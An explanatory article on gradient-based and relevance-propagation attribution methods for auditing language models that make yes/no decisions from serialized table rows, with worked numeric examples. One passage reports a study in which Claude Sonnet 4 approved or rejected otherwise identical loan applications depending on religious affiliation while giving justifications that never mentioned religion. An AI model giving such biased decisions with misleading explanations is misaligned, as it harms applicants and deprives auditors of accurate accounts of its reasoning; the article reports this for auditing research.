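# Gradient-based attribution for language models that decide from tabular data

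## What does it mean to explain a language model's decision about a table row?

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input, such as a pixel for an image classifier or a piece of text for a language model, contributed to a neural network's output. They use the network's gradient, the set of derivatives that describe how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

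A bank that keeps loan applications as rows in a spreadsheet, or a hospital that keeps patient records the same way, can write a row out in words and ask a language model for a yes or no. An auditor who sees only the answer will want to know which entries in the row produced it, for example whether the applicant's income or sex mattered. Attribution methods give each entry a number, but what that number can mean depends on how the row is presented to the model and on how we define "mattering".

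### From a row to a yes or no

One example is a car listing with ten fields, each a named attribute with its value. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods for examining the internals of language models, used these ten attributes for models that recommend whether to buy a car. The values here are invented.

| brand | year | color | horsepower | drivetrain | mpg | seats | interior | condition | price |
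|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 2014 | White | 180 | FWD | 35 | 5 | Cloth | Used | $12,500 |

A language model reads text, so someone has to write the row out. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, use the standard name for this step, serialization. One option is a list of keys and values:

> Brand: Toyota / Year: 2014 / Color: White / Horsepower: 180 / Drivetrain: FWD / MPG: 35 / Seats: 5 / Interior: Cloth / Condition: Used / Price: $12,500

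Another is a sentence:

> A white 2014 Toyota with FWD and 180 horsepower that gets 35 mpg, seats 5 and has a cloth interior, in used condition, for $12,500.

Both versions contain the same facts and end with a prompt such as "Purchase recommendation (yes/no):". The format alone can still change a model's decisions, as Azime and colleagues found for loans.

The model's tokenizer then splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, in the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running representation at every token position (*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, 2026). Attention, an operation in each layer, lets a position take in information from earlier positions.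 The representation at the last position, just after the question, can therefore combine all ten fields. A final matrix turns this representation into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

Only two of those scores matter for a yes-or-no decision. The logit difference is

Δ(x) = logit_yes(x) − logit_no(x),

where x is the input. A positive Δ means that the model favors "yes". The odds of "yes" against "no" are e to the power Δ, so if "yes" scores 7 and "no" scores 5, then Δ = 2 and the model favors "yes" by about 7.4 to 1. Taking the difference removes movements that have no bearing on the choice: an edit that raised both logits by three points would leave Δ where it was. The difference also changes smoothly. A tiny shift in an embedding will usually leave the printed word "yes" as it is, but it will move Δ a little, and gradient methods need a quantity that moves.

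### A field has no input slot of its own

A conventional tabular model, such as a logistic regression, takes the row as a list of numbers in which mpg always has the same position. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, starts from this setting, where the input has d coordinates, one per feature, and the explanation gives one number for each. With such a model, we can directly compute how the output would change if mpg went from 35 to 35.1.

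A language model reads a field such as mpg as a span of one or more tokens, so it has no single numeric input for mpg that can be changed slightly. The value "35" may be one token or two, and "$12,500" will probably take several. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) describes numbers in a table as turning into token strings of variable length. Even when "34", "35" and "36" are one token each, their embeddings are separate entries in the lookup table, so the embedding of "35" need not lie between the other two.

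The span of tokens for a field also depends on the serialization. In the key-value version, the label "MPG" and the value "35" both plausibly belong to the field. In the sentence version, "white", "2014" and "Toyota" have no labels, and words like "with" and "that" belong to no field. Getting one score per field requires choosing which tokens count and then combining their scores. Attribution methods compute a score for every dimension of every embedding, and practitioners usually reduce these to one score per token, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Zhong and colleagues then sum the token scores within each field.

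The model can still find a field. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables as comma-separated text and hid the correct answer in one column among up to 60 distractors. The model located the column and copied from it almost without error. Rounding the numbers, which shortens their token strings, did not change its accuracy on ordinary prediction tasks. Accuracy did fall as the model had to combine more columns. An auditor can therefore usually assume that a language model can read the mpg figure, but this does not show that the model uses it.

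### Three questions behind one score

An attribution score is a number for a token or a field that expresses how much it contributed to the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) writes it φᵢ(x), for feature i of input x. The notation is a useful reminder that the score belongs to one particular row. The difficulty is the word "contributed", because people use it for three different questions:

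- Which fields does the model's output depend on?
- Which fields predict the real outcome?
- Which fields would a person find a convincing reason?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a feature can help predict a model's output even if the model doesn't depend on it. They trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then explained the model with two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. The version that breaks the links between features gave body mass index no credit, which is correct for a model that never received it. The version that follows correlations in the data gave it credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

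Both answers are correct, one about the data and the other about the model. Chen and colleagues recommend the version that follows the data for a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, since the biologist cares about the disease and hardly at all about the model. They recommend the version that follows the model for a rejected loan applicant. They tested the loan recommendation on a model that predicts default by resetting each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the rankings followed the model than when they followed the data.

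An explanation that convinces people may not describe how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Even a measurable benefit to users is little evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

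The opposite danger is an explanation that reads well but leaves out the cause of the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio both times. It treated the ratio as disqualifying in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. A loan officer would accept either justification, but neither mentions religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

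An auditor mainly needs to know what the model's decision depends on. The aim is to predict what the model will do with the next application, or to find out whether a forbidden field changes the answer, and both are facts about the model. If a model rejects white cars, a faithful explanation has to name color, even if a car buyer would find that reason silly. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than to expect perfect faithfulness.

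### The resampling test

Dependence is something one can measure. Take a row, replace the value of one field with a random draw from its range, hold the other fields fixed, and see whether the answer changes. Then repeat. A field is causally relevant if

P[ f(x with field i redrawn) ≠ f(x) ] > τ,

where f is the model's yes or no and τ is a small tolerance. Zhong and colleagues redrew each field 10,000 times and set τ at 1%.

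Suppose a model outputs yes exactly when a car is used and gets at least 30 mpg. Its output for the Toyota is yes. In the Pando data, mpg is a whole number from 10 to 60. Of those 51 values, 20 are below 30, so redrawing mpg flips the output 39% of the time. Condition is either new or used, so redrawing it flips the output half the time. Redrawing color or price never changes the output.

For a new car with the same 35 mpg, the answer is no, and changing the mpg figure never changes it. The rule uses mpg, but the decision about this car doesn't depend on it. A claim about the model's rule therefore requires redrawing field values in many different rows. Averaged over randomly drawn cars, redrawing mpg flips about 24% of answers and redrawing condition flips about 30%. Testing many rows also helps when either of two fields is enough for a yes. If the rule were "used or at least 30 mpg", the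 Toyota would meet both conditions, so changing either field alone would leave the answer at yes, and a test on that one row would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither field.

The test counts only flips, so it misses a field that moves Δ from 5 to 3 without changing the answer. It would also miss a rule that applies only to prices above $99,900, at the very top of the Pando range, because the flips would fall below the 1% threshold. Surface wording can also cause a flip. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can be enough to change a language model's output. This is one reason to draw many values rather than rely on a single edit.

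Redrawing one field at a time also produces odd rows. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that methods of this kind routinely query the model on combinations that never occur in practice. A car with 600 horsepower and 60 mpg is an example. Zhong and colleagues drew their numeric fields uniformly from fixed ranges, so such cars were not unusual for their models. On a real loan table, a redraw might produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and an auditor would learn little about actual applicants from the model's answer.

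### What an auditor can see

The resampling test is a black-box method because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the model's internals, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists as weights, activations and gradients. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Some services provide access between these two levels. If a service reports the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", subtracting one from the other gives Δ exactly, but the gradient of Δ is still unavailable.

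The easiest black-box method is to ask the model for its reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this is introspection, because the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it produced that answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that the explanations of 18 recent models helped observers predict the models' answers on similar cases, but that 5–15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. An auditor reviewing a single loan decision cannot easily tell whether its explanation is one of the misleading ones.

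Resampling avoids that problem but requires many runs of the model. Ten fields with 10,000 draws each require 100,000 runs, and an auditor may be limited to far fewer. A gradient-based method scores every token with one backward pass through the network, but the scores only estimate dependence. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading any attribution, including a gradient-based one, as the effect of intervening on a feature unless further assumptions hold.

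Checking the estimate requires a model whose relevant fields are already known. Nobody knows those fields for a commercial model that evaluates loan applications. Researchers therefore train a decision rule into a model themselves, such as "yes if the car is used", so that they know in advance which fields should score high. Zhong and colleagues built 720 small models this way.

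## How is a gradient score computed for each field?

The simplest gradient scores take five steps:

1. Run the serialized row through the model, keeping the embedding e_t of each token t.
2. Compute the logit difference Δ(x) at the position where the model is about to answer.
3. Backpropagate Δ to the embeddings. Each token gets a gradient vector g_t = ∂Δ/∂e_t, with one derivative for each dimension of its embedding.
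4. Reduce each gradient vector to a single number.
5. Combine the numbers of all the tokens that make up a field.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. Developers use it in training to adjust a model's weights, but here we keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input. One backward pass is enough for all the tokens because Δ is a single number. How we reduce the vectors and combine the tokens can determine which field gets the highest score.

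### Which output to differentiate

The idea comes from image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network's class score, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The paper ranks pixels by the size of these derivatives to find the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. A color pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the paper uses the largest.

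Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, point out that with text the gradient reaches only as far as the embeddings, because tokens are discrete. The linear approximation becomes

Δ(x + δ) ≈ Δ(x) + Σ_t g_t · δ_t,

where δ_t is a small shift in the embedding of token t and the dot stands for the dot product.

Differentiating Δ gives different scores from differentiating the "yes" logit alone. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates why with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Scores for "barking" alone are usually highest for the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". Scores for "barking" rather than "crying" highlight "dog", and scores for "barking" rather than "walking" highlight "stop". In a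 car prompt, differentiating the "yes" logit alone would probably give high scores to the words "(yes/no):", which raise both the "yes" and "no" logits. Yin and Neubig also tested sentences in which grammar determines which word should matter, and scores for a difference between two outputs generally agreed with the grammar better than scores for one output.

An auditor could also differentiate the probability of "yes". If "yes" and "no" are the only options and p is the probability of "yes", the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of Δ. This factor keeps the ranking of fields within a row the same but changes the scale from row to row. A car with Δ = 5 would carry about a sixteenth of the weight of a car with Δ = 2. The choice of gradient therefore affects averages over rows, such as those Zhong and colleagues took over ten cars at a time.

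### Gradient norm and gradient × input

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. In Pando, the score of a field is the sum of the norms of its tokens:

score(field) = Σ_{t in field} ‖g_t‖, where ‖g_t‖ = √(Σ_j g_{t,j}²).

Moving a token's embedding a tiny distance ε in any direction changes Δ by at most about ε‖g_t‖. The norm therefore measures sensitivity to the most effective small nudge, but there may be no other value of the field in that direction. The norm is never negative, so a high score for mpg doesn't show whether 35 mpg counted for or against buying the car. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study partly for this reason.

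Researchers compute the score in different ways. Yin and Neubig add up the absolute values of the derivatives (the L1 norm) instead of taking the gradient's length (the L2 norm), and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses both norms. Zhang and colleagues add up the squares without taking the square root.

Gradient × input, the other common score, is the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, g_t · e_t. It estimates the input's contribution to Δ, while the gradient is the rate at which Δ changes with the input. In a linear model where each mile per gallon adds 0.1 to Δ, the gradient for mpg is 0.1 for every car, but gradient × input is 3.5 for a car that gets 35 mpg. For a language model, the product estimates how much Δ would drop if the token's embedding shrank to zero. Its sign can separate fields that favor "yes" from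 fields that favor "no". Comparing with zero is a weakness because a vector of zeros does not represent a car whose mileage is unknown.

Gradients can be erratic from one input to the next, so some methods average them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings many times and averages the gradients. Zhang and colleagues instead average over texts from the dataset that the model represents in nearly the same way, raising a token's score if similar tokens have high gradients in those texts. In their illustration, a plain gradient fails to highlight the memory size in a computer's product description, but including the descriptions of similar computers corrects this.

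### An example in which the ranking flips

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. In one listing, "mpg = 35" takes two tokens. The first has gradient (3, 4) and embedding (1, −1), and the second has gradient (0, 1) and embedding (2, 0.5). "Color = black" takes one token, with gradient (0, 4.5) and embedding (1, 1). The gradient norms are 5 and 1 for the mpg tokens and 4.5 for the color token.

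| Score | mpg = 35 | color = black | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradient norms | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4.5 | mpg |
| Mean of gradient norms | (5 + 1)/2 = 3 | 4.5 | color |
| Gradient × input, dot product | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 4.5 | color |
| Gradient × input, squared | 25 + 0.25 = 25.25 | 20.25 | mpg |

Every row of the table uses the same model and the same car. The sum and the mean give different results because of the second mpg token, which has little effect on Δ. That token raises the sum from 5 to 6 and lowers the mean from 5 to 3. Summing raises the scores of fields that take many tokens, while averaging lowers the score of a field whose influence comes from only one of its tokens.

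With gradient × input, the score for mpg is close to zero. Its first token contributes 3 − 4 = −1 and its second 0.5, so by this estimate 35 mpg counts slightly against buying, while black counts strongly for it. The last row uses Zhang and colleagues' version of gradient × input, which multiplies gradient and embedding dimension by dimension, squares the products and adds them up. Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel, and mpg again scores highest. Two auditors could therefore both report "gradient × input" for this car and disagree about which field mattered more.

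In the Pando models, summed gradient norms differ widely between fields even when the rule does not use them. Zhong and colleagues averaged the summed norms of each car field over models whose rule did not use it, and got 8.4 for color, 13.7 for the number of seats, 20.1 for mpg, 29.6 for year, 36.3 for horsepower and 45.6 for price. Apart from year and horsepower, the order follows the number of digits. Token count is a likely reason, though the model may also have associated price with buying before it was trained on a rule. Raw sums are a poor way to compare price with color, because color averaged 25.8 in the models whose rule did use it, which is less than the average for an unused price.

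### Does the field's name count?

To score the field "MPG: 35", an auditor can use the gradients at the value tokens alone or include those at the label tokens. The resampling test replaces only the value, so it corresponds to using the value tokens alone. The gradient at "MPG" measures how Δ would respond to a small change in the label, and that response could be large if the model relies on the label to interpret the number.

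Including field names also treats fields unequally when the row is a sentence, because only some fields have a label. Summed norms can only grow as tokens are added, so the label in "180 horsepower" would raise that field's score, while "white" has no label to add. The dollar sign and comma in "$12,500" cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Counting only the value is simpler for an audit of what would happen if the value changed. The tokens of the question at the end of the prompt also have gradients, but they belong to no field.

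### Why integrated gradients average along a path

A gradient describes the model at one point, and the model may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though changing only x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A model that stops responding to mpg somewhere above 30 would present the same problem for a car that gets 35.

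Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. For example, if the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the line runs through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. If the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, whereas the gradient at the actual input alone would give a score of 0.

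For a language model, the score of dimension j of token t is

IG_{t,j} = (e_{t,j} − e′_{t,j}) × ∫₀¹ ∂Δ(e′ + α(e − e′)) / ∂e_{t,j} dα,

where e holds the embeddings of the actual prompt and e′ those of the reference input x′. Adding up the dimensions gives the score of a token, and adding up the tokens gives the score of a field. The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ_t Σ_j IG_{t,j} = Δ(x) − Δ(x′).

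If Δ is 2 for the car and −1 for the reference input, the scores sum to 3, and a field with a score of 1.2 accounts for 40% of the difference. Completeness also requires that a field's score be the plain sum of its token scores, because only a plain sum preserves the total. Zhang and colleagues instead square the integrated gradients before adding them, which loses both the signs and the total.

Completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the variables. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with both variables at 0 in the reference input and at 1 and 3 in the actual input, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the line between the two inputs. The Shapley value, which averages each variable's contribution over the orders in which the variables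 could change, gives each of them ½. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective.

They defend their choice with axioms. One is that if two inputs differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this axiom in the example above. Another is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. Relevance propagation methods such as RelP don't guarantee this, because they change the rules of the backward pass. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these and some further axioms, including equal treatment of variables that play the same role. But Sarpong and Commey point out that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer integrated gradients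 only within that class.

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of Δ(x) − Δ(x′), although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is not close to this difference. In the example above, ten evenly spaced points give a score of 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98, if we count the slope at the corner as 0. The formula reduces to gradient × input when the only point is the actual input and the reference input is all zeros.

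### What to compare the row with

Every score from integrated gradients is relative to the reference input. In the earlier linear model, where each mile per gallon adds 0.1 to Δ, a car with 35 mpg scores +1.5 for mpg if the reference input is a car with 20 mpg, and −1.5 if it is a car with 50. Both scores are correct, because each measures the change in Δ from a different reference car.

For images, the usual reference input is a black image. Text has no obvious counterpart. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

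Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the reference input for text. They acknowledge that no text produces such an input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, with zero as the limiting case. They also recommend a reference input whose output is close to zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the whole output. For Δ, that means an input for which the model finds "yes" and "no" about equally likely. An auditor would have to check this, since a model may well favor "no" when every field is blank.

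A padding token is the filler that brings texts in a batch to the same length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that models never learn a useful embedding for it, so its embedding could happen to be close to that of a meaningful word. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which some models learn to treat as a stand-in for any missing word. Switching from padding to mask greatly improved integrated gradients with BERT-family models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For models without a mask token, such as GPT-2, Enguehard still uses padding.

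Another row of the table can also serve as the reference. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing reference data by asking what one wants to measure differences against, which for a rejected applicant may be an applicant the model approved. If both rows use the same template, the labels and connecting words are identical, so e − e′ is zero for them and so are their scores. A field also scores zero if both rows have the same value, however much the model relies on it. For example, condition scores zero when both cars are listed as used. The two prompts must also line up token by token, which is difficult when prices such as "$9,500" and "$12,500" may split into different numbers of tokens.

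### Points that are no token's embedding

The straight line from a reference input to "35" passes through vectors that do not correspond to any token. The model was not trained on these vectors, and Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that its gradients there may poorly reflect how it processes real text. They measured the average distance from points on such paths to the nearest word in the vocabulary. For film-review sentences, it was 0.30 with BERT and 0.67 with RoBERTa, a related model.

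Their discretized version keeps the path closer to real words. Starting from the actual word, the algorithm picks an anchor from the word's nearest neighbors in the vocabulary. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that would break a steady progression from the word to the reference input, and repeats the search from the anchor. For "35", the path might run through other numbers. The distance from the path to the nearest word fell to 0.17 with BERT and 0.44 with RoBERTa, and the scores remain complete. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a real word near each.

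Sanyal and Ren reported that their method explained predictions better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard repeated the comparison on the same three models and datasets with the mask token as the reference input, ordinary integrated gradients did better on 26 of 27 measurements. For these classifiers, the choice of reference input seems to have mattered more than keeping the intermediate inputs close to real words. Neither study tested table rows, where a point partway between the reference input and a number could cause different problems from a point partway to an adjective.

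Enguehard is more concerned with preserving the meaning of the whole sentence. Ordinary integrated gradients move all the words at once, so halfway along the path every word is a blend of its baseline and actual values, and the sentence may have lost its meaning. Sequential integrated gradients move one word at a time and hold the others at their actual values. In a car listing, the model would receive the real brand, price and condition while only the mpg figure changed.

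This version is complete for each word separately, meaning the scores of a word's dimensions add up to F(x) − F(x with that word masked), where F is the model's output. The scores for the whole text no longer add up to the overall difference in output. With BERT and 50 points per path, they missed it by 4.82, compared with 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients.

The equation for a single word also implies that the word's score is the drop in output when the word is masked, apart from a scaling factor common to all the words. One extra run of the model gives that drop without any gradients. Yin and Neubig call this input erasure, although they use zeros in place of a mask. Enguehard found that the sequential version beat the other gradient methods in most comparisons, but the tests worked by masking words and did not include erasure among the methods compared. The results therefore support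 changing one word at a time, but do not show whether the gradients helped. If an auditor moves all the tokens of one field together, the total is likewise the effect of blanking out the field, which one extra run can also measure.

### Passes and software

The cost depends on how many times the model has to run forward and backward for each row:

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
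| Gradient norm or gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with k noisy copies | k | k |
| Integrated gradients with m points | m, plus 1 to check the total | m |
| Sequential integrated gradients, n words | n × m | n × m |
| Input erasure, n words | n + 1 | 0 |

For a car listing of 60 words and 50 points per path, sequential integrated gradients need 3,000 forward and 3,000 backward passes, while ordinary integrated gradients need about 50 of each. Enguehard suggests using fewer points. On review sentences of about 25 words, the sequential version scored better with 10 points than the ordinary version did with 250, which takes about the same number of passes. The sequential version is still slow on long texts, and 2,000 film reviews took about five days with BERT on a single graphics card.

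Two open-source Python libraries cover most of these methods. Captum works with PyTorch models, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* uses it to compute integrated gradients. Inseq is specifically for models that generate text. According to Bau Lab, it offers plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the uniform discretized variant, and supports models such as GPT-2 and Llama.

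Anyone who runs either library on a table should check the number of points per path and the target. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran Inseq on Llama and Mistral models with 16 points per path, processed eight at a time to save memory. Sixteen is below the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so anyone who copies this setting should check that the scores add up to the expected total. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) used Inseq to attribute the label word that the model produced. For a decision about a loan or a car, that target would explain "yes" by itself. An auditor who wants to know why the model preferred "yes" to "no" has to set Δ as the target.

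## How does relevance propagation change the backward pass?

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients handle erratic gradients by averaging many of them. Relevance propagation needs only one, modified backward pass. At certain operations in the network, it replaces the true derivative with another rule for sending scores back toward the input. RelP, the strongest white-box method in Pando, is a relevance propagation method.

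### Where gradients go wrong in a transformer

GPT-2, Gemma and most other language models are transformers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token position separately. Backpropagation multiplies the local derivatives of these parts, so a misleading derivative in one part distorts the score of every token whose signal passes through that part.

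Normalization layers rescale the representation to keep its size steady. Suppose a simplified layer divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, gradient × input assigns 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. The two cancel, as they would for any vector, because scaling both inputs by the same factor also scales the length and leaves the output unchanged. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "relevance collapse".

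Activation functions make the network nonlinear, but their curvature can make the gradient a poor measure of a unit's contribution. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = −0.75 the output is −0.17, but the slope is almost exactly zero because the curve is at its lowest point. The gradient through the unit is therefore almost zero even though the unit contributes to the output.

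Some models, including Qwen2 and Gemma 2, also have gated MLPs, which multiply two signals. If the signals are a = 3 and b = 4, their product is 12. The derivative is 4 with respect to a and 3 with respect to b, so gradient × input assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24, twice the output. Both signals in a gated layer come from the same representation, so the excess can compound across layers. If five layers in a row each squared their input, gradient × input would come to 32 times the output.

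Attention also multiplies signals. It compares a "query" vector at one position with a "key" vector at each position it can read from, which gives one raw score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the positions' "value" vectors. If one of two positions has a weight of 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to its raw score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when the weights are equal. The gradient therefore makes the raw score look unimportant, although a large drop in it would shift attention to the other position.

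### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output, here Δ, as a fixed amount of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. The general rule is

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j,

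where x_i is the activation of input i, w_ij is the weight that connects it to neuron j, and R_j is the relevance of that neuron. Developers often add a small number ε to the denominator so that it never gets too close to zero. Each neuron passes on everything it has, so the scores in every layer add up to Δ. In practice, some relevance can end up with the constant bias terms that many layers add.

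Researchers first used LRP to score how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to rank attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, and propagated relevance back only as far as the heads. Some early versions for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

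LRP is closely related to gradient × input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write the relevance of an activation a_i as a_i × ρ_i, where the "propagation coefficient" ρ_i replaces the gradient. With ε = 0, ρ_i follows the ordinary chain rule through linear layers, so LRP and gradient × input differ only where the network is nonlinear. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, relevance also equals the drop in output when one input is set to zero.

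LRP is easy to program. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it in one backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. To modify the gradient, the programmer marks part of a formula as constant, in PyTorch by calling `detach()`. This changes the derivatives but not the model's answer.

### The rules in RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list four special rules for transformers. The last two columns apply them to the examples above.

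| Rule | Operation | Change to the backward pass | Gradient × input | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN | Normalization | Treat the divisor as constant | 0.384 − 0.384 = 0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Identity | GELU and similar activations | Treat the factor Φ(x) as constant | about 0 | −0.17 |
| Half | Product of two signals | Halve the gradient | 12 + 12 = 24 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| AH | Attention head | Treat the attention weights as constant | Credit through values and weights | Credit through values only |

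The LN rule holds the divisor at 5, so the first output is 3/5 and all of its relevance goes to the first input. This restores the total, but it ignores that a larger second input would lengthen the vector and shrink the first output.

The Identity rule is so named because it gives the input of the activation function the same relevance as its output. For the Half rule, the code writes the product ab as ½ab + ½[ab] and treats the bracketed copy as a constant. The value is still 12, but each derivative is half as large.

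The attention output is a weighted sum of values, so the values already account for all of it, and any credit that flows through the weights is surplus. The AH rule removes this surplus by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. This also removes credit for directing attention. If the word "used" in a car listing makes the model attend to the mpg figure, the AH rule credits the mpg tokens for the information that attention copies from them, but gives "used" no credit for its part in selecting them.

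RelP is short for relevance patching, and its purpose is to predict the result of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace an internal activation with the one from a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. The second prompt might be the same car listing with 20 mpg instead of 35. Each replacement needs its own run, so attribution patching estimates the change from gradients instead:

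estimated change = (activation in second prompt − activation in first prompt) · gradient.

RelP uses the same formula with ρ in place of the gradient. Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations they score.

The name RelP does not specify which rules a study used. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the LN and Identity rules to every model in their experiments, and the Half rule only to Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the models with gates. They did not use the AH rule, so attention kept its ordinary gradient. Zhong and colleagues say only that their RelP scores come from "modified backward passes" and do not list the rules in their paper. Anyone repeating the Pando analysis would need to check in the code whether the backward pass treats the attention weights as constant, because this choice can change the results drastically.

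### AttnLRP and the attention weights

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) still passes relevance back through the attention weights. It treats the attention output as a product and gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. If a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5 contribute 4 to the output, each gets 2, while the AH rule gives all 4 to the value. The weights' half passes back through the softmax and then splits equally between queries and keys. In the car example, "used" could now get credit for directing attention to the mpg figure.

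You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an earlier method that freezes the attention weights as the AH rule does. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, masked one token at a time, and correlated each token's score with the resulting change in the logit. On single sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both.

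Much of the error has been attributed to AttnLRP's softmax rule. Switching to frozen attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. Softmax always spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens, even when none of them matters, and AttnLRP then spreads relevance over them as well. The rule also relies on a linear approximation, which can miss the large shift in attention when a token is removed.

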